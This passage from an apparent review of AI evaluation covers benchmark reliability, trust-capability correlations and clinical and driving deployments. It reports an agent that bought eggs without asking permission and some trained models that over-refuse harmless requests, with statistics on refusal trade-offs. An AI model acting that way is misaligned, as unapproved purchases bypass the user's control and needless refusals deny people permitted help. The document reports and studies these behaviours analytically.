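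A properly measured standard deviation would help to tell these agents apart. Let a be the average success rate, n the number of tasks and s the standard deviation of the score from run to run. If tasks and runs are independent, then

pass^2 = a − n × s²

Suppose an agent averages 86% on 361 tasks. If its score never varies, it completes the same tasks every time and pass^2 is also 86%. If its score varies by 1.83 percentage points (s = 0.0183), pass^2 is 74%, the same as for an agent with an 86% chance of completing each task. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so publishing the results for each task would be better.

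The successor, OSWorld 2.0, uses longer tasks. Epoch AI describes 108 of them, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Each task has weighted checkpoints. An agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but it completes the task only if it passes all of them. In September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed a partial score of 46.7% for GPT-5.5. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the same model levels off near 13%, presumably counting only tasks completed in full. An agent can evidently earn almost half of the available credit on average and still finish few tasks.

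The best partial score in the paper was 54.8%. The official leaderboard had not changed between late June and early September, so these results predate the current leading models. The types of failure may still be relevant after the scores are outdated. Agents lost track of constraints, overlooked information that arrived during the task, skipped the final check, and guessed when they could have asked the user. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding.

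### What a measure of autonomous synthesis would need

None of these trials tests every part of autonomous knowledge synthesis, but together they suggest how to build one that does. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to recommend whether a patient's lung nodule needs a biopsy. The agent receives two scans from different years and a referral letter, and it must find the relevant guideline itself. The evaluator can prepare several versions of the case, each with one planted difficulty, and so know the correct response in advance without having to predict how a good recommendation will be worded.

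One version would test the choice of sources by making an outdated guideline easier to find than the current one. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current. A technician then acts on it, although no single component seems to have failed. Checking citations alone would not reveal this kind of error, because the old guideline does support the claim. The evaluator therefore has to record both whether the citation is accurate and which guideline the recommendation follows.

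Another version would use the conflict suggested earlier, between a referral letter that names one lung and scans that show the problem in the other. The agent should withhold any recommendation that depends on resolving that conflict. Since the evaluator planted the discrepancy, no judge model is needed to work out which source is wrong.

To test whether the agent reads visual evidence correctly, the evaluator would replace the later scan with one in which the nodule has not grown. If the recommendation should change and doesn't, the agent has relied on something other than the scan. This test covers only images given to the agent. An agent must also find useful figures in its sources and interpret them correctly, which few benchmarks examine. *ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMR Bench+, a set of 160 research questions that tests whether systems retrieve, place and interpret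 figures from the pages they visit. Shi and colleagues also built the system that scored highest on it.

The last version would leave out the earlier scan. Nobody can judge growth from one image, so the agent should ask for the other and wait. The complete case is just as important here, because an agent that always asks would pass the incomplete one. Whether a question is justified depends on its cost. Let q be the chance that the agent is wrong and that asking would prevent the error, L the cost of the error and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

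q × L > c

If an interruption takes two minutes of a doctor's time and a wrong recommendation wastes 100 minutes, the agent should ask whenever q, the probability that its recommendation is wrong, is above 2%. If the error could delay a cancer diagnosis, the loss L is far larger and the agent should ask at a much lower q. The evaluator can set these values with the clinic, tell the agent what they are, and count both the questions it failed to ask and those it asked unnecessarily.

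## Comparisons across many models and surveys of benchmarks

Few buyers can test every quality separately, so they need to know whether a more accurate model is usually a more trustworthy one. Researchers investigate this by testing many models for both accuracy and trustworthiness and computing the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Several of the studies below use Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranks instead of their scores.

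### Trust scores and general capability

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 multimodal models, seven of them commercial. The best-known ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are dated. The paper's benchmark, MultiTrust-X, has 32 tasks in five areas. Truthfulness covers errors about images and facts, robustness covers unusual or deliberately altered inputs, safety covers harmful output, fairness covers stereotypes and bias, and privacy covers the protection of personal data. Each area has two sub-scores, and the overall trust score is the average of all ten.

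Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between trust scores and general capability, which they measured with two ordinary multimodal benchmarks. They call this relation "moderate" in one place and "limited" in another. Differences in capability account for about half of the variation in trust scores (0.69 squared is 0.48). Some of the correlation arises because the truthfulness tasks include recognising objects and judging spatial relations, which ordinary benchmarks also test.

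The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in capability. The 30 models ranged from early research systems to the leading commercial models of the time. A narrower group, such as a shortlist of leading models, would show a weaker correlation. If capability varied only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would drop to about 0.23.

The correlation also does not show that capability causes trustworthiness, since companies with large budgets may spend more on both. Zhang and colleagues credit the lead of the GPT-4 and Claude models partly to extensive safety work. The best open model they tested, Phi-3.5-Vision, had unusually thorough safety training for an open model.

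Trust and capability rise together across models, but in one experiment, further training raised a model's trust score while making it less accurate. The open model LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on VLGuard, a set of safety examples that consists mainly of refusals. Its trust score rose from 48.5 to 67.4, while its two truthfulness scores fell from 54.1 to 48.0 and from 48.4 to 38.8. Part of the gain in trust was also of doubtful value, because the retrained model often began with "I'm sorry" even when the task was only to identify a risk in a picture.

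Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an image changes a model's answer to a question that doesn't need one. In one task, the text lists several people's passwords, tells the model to keep them private, and then asks for one of them. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of three models refused. The irrelevant images were random noise, blocks of colour and unrelated photographs.

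| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant image | With a relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

MiniGPT-4 would have passed a text-only privacy test perfectly but revealed a third of the passwords when the user attached a meaningless picture. Today's models may not have this weakness, but evaluators can find out only by repeating text-only safety tests with images attached.

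### Models that lead on one quality and trail on another

A single trust score can hide large differences between its parts. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored six parts separately: safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and performance on unusual inputs. No model that reads images came first on all six.

GPT-4o was more accurate than its predecessor GPT-4V and handled misleading images better, but it gave harmful replies to 8.9% of the safety prompts, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4V. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest average accuracy on the hallucination questions, but it gave harmful replies to 26% of the safety prompts. The models' ranking also varied with the type of safety prompt. Llama-3.2 gave slightly fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o when an illustration replaced the sensitive object in a request (10.8% against 11.0%), but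 many more when the harmful request appeared as writing in the image (33.1% against 8.7%).

Privacy is a special case because a correct answer can itself be the failure. GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of recent street views, the right city for 60% and the right ZIP code for 27%. That would be an excellent result on a geography benchmark, but it is a risk for somebody who posts a photograph taken outside their home. The models in the trial rarely refused to answer, and as long as models answer such questions, better accuracy reduces this kind of privacy.

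### One factor behind many scores

The best empirical argument for relying on accuracy is that scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. To measure this, researchers put each benchmark's scores on a common scale and look for the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For model m, with standardised score z on each benchmark b and weight w for that benchmark,

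capability score of m = Σ over b of w_b × z_mb

This weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance when the squared weights add up to 1 is called the eigenvalue, λ. With B benchmarks, the component explains a share λ/B of the total variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an analysis of leading models, reports a λ of 9.53 and a share of 79.4%, which implies 12 benchmarks. In random data, λ exceeded 1.79, or 15% of the variation, only one time in twenty.

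Other analyses reached the same conclusion. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar component in older chat models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method, on many more models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers vision-language tests of skills that robots need, such as judging distance.

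| Analysis | What it covered | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 language models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Leading models, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | Vision-language models, 12 benchmarks | 55.2% |

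In the multimodal result, the main component of the 12 physical benchmarks explained a smaller share of the variation, but it ranked models almost exactly as nine general benchmarks did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.952. A buyer can therefore predict much of a model's standing on tests of spatial skill from how well it reads documents.

One limit of the argument is that the factor leaves 20% to 45% of the variation unexplained, and that remainder may be what a particular buyer needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number predicts most scores well, but cites an analysis that found a second component, which separated models strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics. Many Claude models had that profile at the time. A buyer can't see such differences in a single number. Claude Fable 5.2 has since come first in Anthropic's own chart-reading comparison,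 so the profile may have changed.

The other limit is that benchmark scores can agree because the benchmarks share a flaw. Of the 12 physical benchmarks, CV-Bench was most closely tied to the common component, and it is also one of the benchmarks that Brown and colleagues found partly answerable without images. If several benchmarks reward guessing from the wording, the models that guess best will score higher on all of them.

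### Safety tests that follow capability

A general factor among capability tests supports using accuracy as a guide to trustworthiness only if scores on trustworthiness tests also correlate with that factor. Ren and colleagues checked this for language models by computing the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark's scores and the capability score. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a model rates conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two replies. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675, so MT-Bench correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks usually do with each other.

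This correlation has two possible explanations. More capable models may be better at doing what their users want, in which case accuracy is a good guide to that quality. Or the test may be measuring general capability instead. Ren and colleagues draw the second conclusion and warn of "safetywashing", which means presenting general progress as progress in safety. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to examine the test questions.

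*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines BBQ, a well-known bias test. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' ranks on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report for new commercial models.

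Desai and colleagues made the most up-to-date of these comparisons between capability and safety, although theirs covers text and not images. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked models so similarly that the researchers doubt they measure different things. Safety tests agreed much less, and two tests intended to measure the same thing, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often had a correlation near or below zero. This does not necessarily mean that the tests are bad, since a word such as "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours.

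Desai and colleagues confirmed the pattern with individual answers. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimated

P(model m answers question i correctly) = σ(θ_m − b_i)

where σ is the function used earlier for probes. For every pair of benchmarks, they fitted this model once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. Then they measured how much better the separate abilities predicted answers that they had held back. The AUROC rose by only 0.012 on average for two capability tests, by 0.032 for two safety tests with the same label, and by 0.062 for a refusal test paired with a test of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.

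The results on refusal and over-refusal show why a single average score for safety is misleading. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ahmed and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained models to decline unsuitable images.

Scores on some safety tests were closely related to capability. A shared ability predicted answers on ethics tests nearly as well as it predicted answers on a second capability test. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability. The negative correlation alone doesn't show that more capable models behave worse, because some tests count safe replies and others count harmful ones.

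Desai and colleagues used scoring format and subject to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. A shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared subject. A developer could therefore report three safety benchmarks that agree mainly because the same kind of judge scored them all.

### Accuracy and consistency under rewording

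In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and consistency. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six text benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. Then 34 language models answered all the versions. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option for every version.

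Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with 16 billion to 150 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion. Six of the small models, from several developers, had almost identical accuracy, such as 22% on one benchmark, 25% on another and 27% on a third. Unrelated models would get matching scores if they all chose the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. These six probably account for much of the negative correlation, so it is weak evidence that small models become less consistent as they improve. A buyer can't use their results to judge small models that can do the task.

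The positive correlation also needs some caution, because only eight or nine of the models were large and the calculation treats each model's result on each benchmark as a separate point. A hard benchmark lowers both accuracy and consistency, which raises the correlation even if the models don't differ. Some correlation is also inevitable, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be.

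Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Humanity's First Exam showed the same pattern.

### What surveys of benchmarks found

All these correlations depend on the quality of the tests behind them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark problems published from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, unclear concepts, commercial pressure and the gaming of results.

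One case in the review closely resembles the clinic's problem. A model seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognise the chest drain used to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The patients it missed were those who had not yet been treated, and they most needed a correct reading. In another case, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published on a website before September 5, 2021, but none published there later, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

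Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers and followed their references, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often. The systematic review by Bean and colleagues is better evidence on frequency. Its 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including some with images. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. About 32% included a human baseline, 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

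Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) have since extended *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* to 358 benchmarks published up to November 2026. They sorted the 73 that test reasoning by what the main score depends on.

| What the main score depends on | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | 50 |
| The answer together with the region or moment that supports it, or that location alone | 9 |
| The steps of the reasoning | 3 |
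| Criticism, self-correction or the editing of knowledge | 11 |

Li and colleagues attribute the imbalance to cost, because collecting checked reasoning steps is far more expensive than copying the answers to an exam. One person did much of the classification for the survey, but even if a few benchmarks were misclassified, tests that score only the answer would still be the large majority. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that such tests can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning, and cites cases in which models reached correct answers through wrong steps. Scoring the reasoning is becoming more common, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), although such scores don't test faithfulness.

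The gap is wider in specialist fields. Of 43 benchmarks in areas such as medicine, science and finance, 35 score fixed answers and only one checks the state of a system after the model has acted. Such a check can reveal when a model ignores its instructions. In a robotics test in the survey, researchers kept the scene the same but gave a robot's model a new instruction. The robot followed it in 13.2% of trials. In 60.9%, it carried out the movement it had memorised in training, which a test with only the original instructions would have counted as a success.

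### Choosing between two models with close scores

A correlation says much more about models that are far apart than about models that are close together. Suppose that capability and trust scores both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation r. If one model is ahead of another by d standard deviations in capability, the chance that it is also ahead in trust is

P = Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses the correlation from MultiTrust-X and a much stronger one, close to the value for the physical benchmarks.

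| Lead in capability | r = 0.69 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 75% | 98% |
| 2 | 91% | Over 99% |

A large lead in accuracy is therefore a sensible reason to prefer a model when nothing else is known, but a small lead predicts which model is more trustworthy only slightly better than chance, even if accuracy and trustworthiness correlate at 0.95 across all models. The calculation also assumes the small lead is real, which sampling error often makes doubtful.

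Two current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, have the same score on MMMU-Pro, but in the trial by Kelly and colleagues GPT-6.2 Astra was 20 points ahead on the vision families when all sixteen attempts had to succeed. With only 51 families, that gap is uncertain by up to about 15 points either way, and the choice of tasks may have favoured OpenAI. The result is still more useful than the tied score to a buyer who needs repeatable image reading.

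A clinic that has shortlisted models by accuracy can compare the last two on 200 of its own scans, looking only at scans that only one of them reads correctly. If one model is right on 13 of 16 such scans, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. A split of 11 to 5 or wider would occur about 21% of the time, so that result would not settle which model is more accurate. The clinic would do better to have a radiologist judge how serious each of the 16 errors is.

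## Observations of systems in use

A clinic using a model can discover things that a test on stored scans doesn't reveal. Patients move during X-rays, uploads fail, and a busy doctor may sign a draft report after a quick look. Staff can also see whether a wrong reading delayed someone's treatment or only took up half a minute of a radiologist's time.

Errors are harder to count in daily use than in a test, though. An incident report rarely includes the number of similar cases that went well, so it can't provide an error rate. Hospitals and companies choose which results to publish. People also correct many mistakes before anyone records them. If a person reviews every draft, then

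recorded error rate = d × (1 − c) × r

where d is the share of drafts with a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and r is the share of the remaining errors that somebody later notices and records. Suppose that r is 10%. A recorded error rate of 0.1% could mean that 10% of drafts had a serious error and reviewers corrected 90% of them, or that 1% had one and reviewers corrected none. Removing the reviewers would be dangerous in the first clinic and make no difference in the second.

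### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a model that uses photographs of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. On about 25,000 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the model was at least as accurate as the people who normally graded them. However, the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning model that grades eye photographs. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, poor lighting produced photographs that the model could not grade, and weak internet connections delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments. These problems came mostly from conditions at the clinics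 rather than from the model, which was right not to grade dark photographs.

A larger trial followed at nine primary care sites. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients whom the model screened between December 2018 and March 2020. A retina specialist also read every image, and other specialists set the reference diagnosis. For disease that threatened the patient's sight, the results in percent were:

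| | Model | Specialist who re-read the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Share of diseased patients detected | 91.4 | 84.8 |
| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 95.4 | 95.5 |

The trial recorded the model's reading and the specialist's separately, so human corrections could not hide the model's errors. The two readings also show that specialist review can do harm. If the specialist's reading had always replaced the model's, the programme would have missed about seven more of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease.

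The earlier score predicted the model's accuracy well, but it could not predict how many patients would get a usable result. If a tenth of photographs are ungradable and the model reads 95% of the others correctly, only 85.5% of patients get a correct reading. The rest of the benefit depends on good lighting, internet connections and someone to see the patients the model can't assess.

### Drafted reports in an American hospital system

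The Thai model only sorted images into categories, but newer systems draft a report for a radiologist to edit and sign. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied one such system at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals. The model, trained on Northwestern's own records, receives the new X-ray, an earlier one, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. It usually produces a draft within four seconds. Radiologists could open the draft as a template in their usual software.

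Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used drafts for 11,980 of the X-rays in the study. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number of earlier X-rays, matched by radiologist and by whether they showed the chest. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This would save about 98 hours across all the reports, although Huang and colleagues give the saving as "over 63". Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no such change, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the result. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen the drafts more often for easy images.

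For the median chest X-ray draft, the radiologists replaced, added or deleted a number of words equal to 31% of the draft's length. For other X-rays, the median was 63%. Some of these edits probably concerned style, so the percentages do not measure how many drafts had medical errors.

Two checks found no loss of quality in the final reports. In a blinded review of 800 reports, other radiologists gave similar accuracy ratings to the half written with a draft and the half written without one. Radiologists later added corrections or other addenda to 17 of the 11,980 assisted reports and 16 of the 11,980 earlier ones. These counts are too small to rule out a rate anywhere from about half to twice the earlier one, and they include only problems that somebody noticed.

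Huang and colleagues had also scored the model with automatic measures that compare its text with radiologists' reports. These scores don't reliably predict how much time a draft will save. Drafts for parts of the body other than the chest needed about twice as much rewriting as chest drafts, but there was no evidence that they saved less time.

The same group later tried AI-drafted reports for CT scans, which take longer to describe. In a study of 52,230 scans, Carey (2025), *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, reports that the drafts cut reporting time by 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter. The rate of addenda again did not change.

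### A randomised comparison in China

In *From Bench to Bedside*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model that drafts chest X-ray reports, with 297 patients at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without the drafts. For each patient, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release. Five experts rated the junior radiologists' reports. The same experts had rated unedited drafts in an earlier test on 300 other X-rays.

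| | Unedited drafts, earlier test | Junior radiologists alone | Junior radiologists with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality, out of 5 | 3.22 | 4.11 | 4.37 |
| Average time, seconds | – | 146.6 | 119.4 |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | – | 36.4% | 55.2% |

Junior radiologists wrote slightly better reports with the system's drafts than without them, and finished 18.5% faster, even though the unedited drafts scored well below what the juniors achieved alone. That score was a good reason not to release drafts unedited, but it was a poor predictor of how well a radiologist would do with the model's help.

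The rise in pneumonia diagnoses, about 56 of the 297 patients, is harder to judge. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn uncertain observations into definite diagnoses. More definite diagnoses help patients who have pneumonia but lead to unnecessary treatment for those who don't. The paper does not compare the extra diagnoses with an independent test, so the higher quality ratings do not show how many were correct.

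The trial also had only three radiologists in each group. If one group included a faster or more decisive person, adding patients would not remove the difference. *A DeepSeek-Powered AI System for Automated Chest Radiograph Interpretation in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports similar results under a different trial registration, with a time saving of 18.3%. The two papers share much of their text, so the second adds little independent support.

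### How review hides differences between models

Unedited drafts vary much more than the final reports in these trials suggest. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* describes a blinded test in which three chest radiologists rated reports on emergency patients. They seriously disagreed with 13.9% of the reports written by other radiologists. For reports written by the five models, the share ranged from 5.3% for AIRead to 43.0% for Lingshu, with MedGemma at 16.8%.

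A hospital that counted only the errors left after review might not notice such a gap. Suppose reviewers correct 95% of MedGemma's serious errors and 98% of Lingshu's, because they trust Lingshu less. About 0.84% of final reports would contain a serious error with MedGemma and 0.86% with Lingshu. The two models would look equally safe, but reviewers would have two and a half times as many serious errors to find with Lingshu.

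Reviewers may also be better at rejecting a suggestion than at noticing an omission. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) covers 1,054 chest X-rays at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. An image classifier suggested findings, eight radiologists accepted or rejected them, and a template turned the accepted ones into a report. The radiologists removed at least one suggestion in 46.7% of cases and added a finding in only 3.1%.

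This difference could mean that the classifier suggested too much and missed very little, or that the radiologists checked its suggestions carefully but didn't search as hard for anything else. The study did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right. The median reporting time for X-rays that the software classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, which is a welcome reduction but a concern if the software missed something. The radiologists had also read the same images without the software at least four weeks earlier, so the study can't fully separate the software's effect from that of a second reading.

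People's habits can change as they get used to a system. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a reader study outside routine care in which radiologists accepted more of the AI drafts as the trial went on. They may have learned when the model was dependable or become less careful. A hospital can tell which happened by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error, under supervision and before the report reaches anyone, and recording how often reviewers catch it.

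### An alarm for collapsed lungs

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues also used the drafted reports to identify patients who needed urgent attention for an unexpected collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The software screened 97,651 X-rays in real time over eleven weeks in 2024. Doctors did not see its alerts, so they could not correct any before the researchers counted them.

| | Urgent, unexpected pneumothorax | No such finding |
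|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 54 |
| No alert | 9 | 97,564 |

The software found 24 of 33 urgent cases, or 73%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. In earlier tests, commercial pneumothorax detectors had found between 63% and 90% of cases, so the result in use was roughly what a buyer might have expected. The 54 other alerts were less of a nuisance than they appear, because 32 of them were for patients who had a pneumothorax that did not meet all the criteria for an alert.

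Accuracy is almost useless for judging this software, which flags urgent X-rays. It classified 99.94% of the X-rays correctly, but software that never raised an alert would have scored 99.97%. A clinic needs to know how many urgent cases the software finds and how many alerts staff must check to find them. Here, staff had about one alert a day to check.

The software's alert could have changed the care of two patients. The emergency department discharged one after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later. The other patient's care team noticed the pneumothorax only after oxygen levels fell, 11 hours after the X-ray. Software alerts were usually ready within half a minute, while radiologists typically took about 25 minutes to notify the clinical team. The accuracy figures treat the radiologists' final reports as correct, so a pneumothorax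 that both the software and the radiologist missed would count as a correct negative.

### General-purpose models in a lung clinic

Each of the medical systems discussed so far was built for one specialty. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose products on 120 consecutive patients in Türkiye from October to December 2025. For each patient, the products received a standard form with symptoms and examination results, and any chest X-ray, and had to give one diagnosis. Three lung specialists received the same material, and the reference diagnosis was the one at least two of them agreed on.

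ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference for 65.0% of patients, Microsoft Copilot for 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash for 48.3%. The doctor who examined the patients matched it for 90.8%. Always answering "asthma" would have matched it for 35.8%.

The results for individual diseases show why a single percentage is not enough. ChatGPT identified all four patients with pneumonia, but it diagnosed pneumonia in 11 patients altogether. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed all three patients with lung cancer in the reference. One table in the paper shows that Gemini found one of them, but another lists no lung cancer diagnoses by Gemini. Three patients are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a clinic would want to investigate these misses before worrying about the average.

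GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company as ChatGPT-5.2, scored 80.9% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions in Microsoft's stress tests. A clinic that used this score to predict ChatGPT-5.2's performance would have overestimated it by about 16 points. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the quiz questions are multiple-choice. The material was also tidier than in ordinary use, since a doctor had already taken the history and filled in the form.

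This test was prospective and involved real patients, but the models' answers did not affect care, so it did not observe the models in use. There is little evidence from actual use. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Only five were prospective or took place in real workflows, and none had a low risk of bias. Most of the technical studies reported failed or unusable outputs poorly. If researchers drop the cases in which a model produced no report, the error rate does not count those failures.

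The evidence on speed is mixed too. Huang, Zhu and Ni cite a study in which AI assistance cut the reading time for brain scans from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, doctors took 18.3 seconds to edit a model's summary of the findings and 12.2 seconds to edit a radiologist's. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) found that doctors were more accurate with such models than without them, while studies of the models alone gave conflicting results.

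The evidence lacks a trial in which doctors treat patients with and without a current general-purpose model and researchers track the patients' outcomes. Researchers would have to save the model's first answer as well as the final report, count failed uploads and refusals, and establish the correct diagnosis independently of both the answer and the report. They would also need many doctors, because differences between a few individuals can look like an effect of the model. Companies will probably have replaced the model by the time such a trial is complete, so hospitals also need to keep measuring after each update.

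### Driverless cars

Automated driving has better field data than most medical uses. A driverless car combines cameras with other sensors and responds with actions instead of text. In *Towards deployment-centric multimodal AI beyond vision and language*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that vehicles relying on vision alone struggle in poor light and bad weather, and that a deployed system must also cope when a sensor fails.

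In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, Waymo's researchers estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate is uncertain because such crashes are rare. But the mileage is known, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. US rules also require companies to report crashes, so Waymo can't simply leave out the bad ones.

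Waymo's tests before large-scale use correctly predicted the direction of later results. In 2021, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Arizona. The simulated car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and most of them when it replaced the other driver. These tests measured whether a crash happened, which was the outcome that mattered, while a benchmark of labelled road photographs would have measured only one step towards avoiding a crash.

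The result applies to the whole service, including its maps, maintenance and choice of where to drive. It does not show that the same software would be as safe in a city with heavy snow. Waymo's own staff did the analysis. Estimates of human crash rates also depend on how many minor crashes go unreported, although this matters less for serious injuries.

### A purchase that nobody approved

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites through an on-screen browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It ordered a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to request confirmation before a purchase.

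The agent used the shop without difficulty, but it treated a request to find something as permission to buy it, and then skipped the confirmation. An accuracy score for clicking the right buttons would not reveal this mistake, and a test that checked only whether the eggs had been ordered might even count it as a success.

A more relevant test did give some warning. OpenAI reported before the incident that Operator asked for confirmation in about 92% of the test cases where it should have. If that rate held in use and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one missed confirmation in ten purchases would be

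1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

One unapproved purchase is therefore unsurprising, but it can't confirm the 92% figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many purchases Operator made that week or how often it asked first. A newspaper columnist was also far more likely than an ordinary customer to publicise the mistake.

The surrounding software also failed, because it let the agent use a stored payment method without separate approval. If the payment service had required the customer to enter a code before it charged the card, it would have stopped the order whatever the model decided. The model would still have made its mistake, and the developer could have counted it from the unapproved requests.

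## Frameworks that combine the measures

A clinic that tests a model in all these ways has to decide whether to use it based on very different kinds of numbers. The model might read 94% of scans correctly, contradict itself on 6%, take four seconds per scan and skip one confirmation in twelve. Anyone who designs a framework for such decisions has to choose which qualities to include, how to put unlike scores on one scale, whether to average them and where to set a minimum.

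### From many scores to one decision

The choice of which qualities to include implicitly weights the overall score. If an evaluator averages eight qualities equally and one of them is running cost, a low running cost can offset dangerous behaviour in the average.

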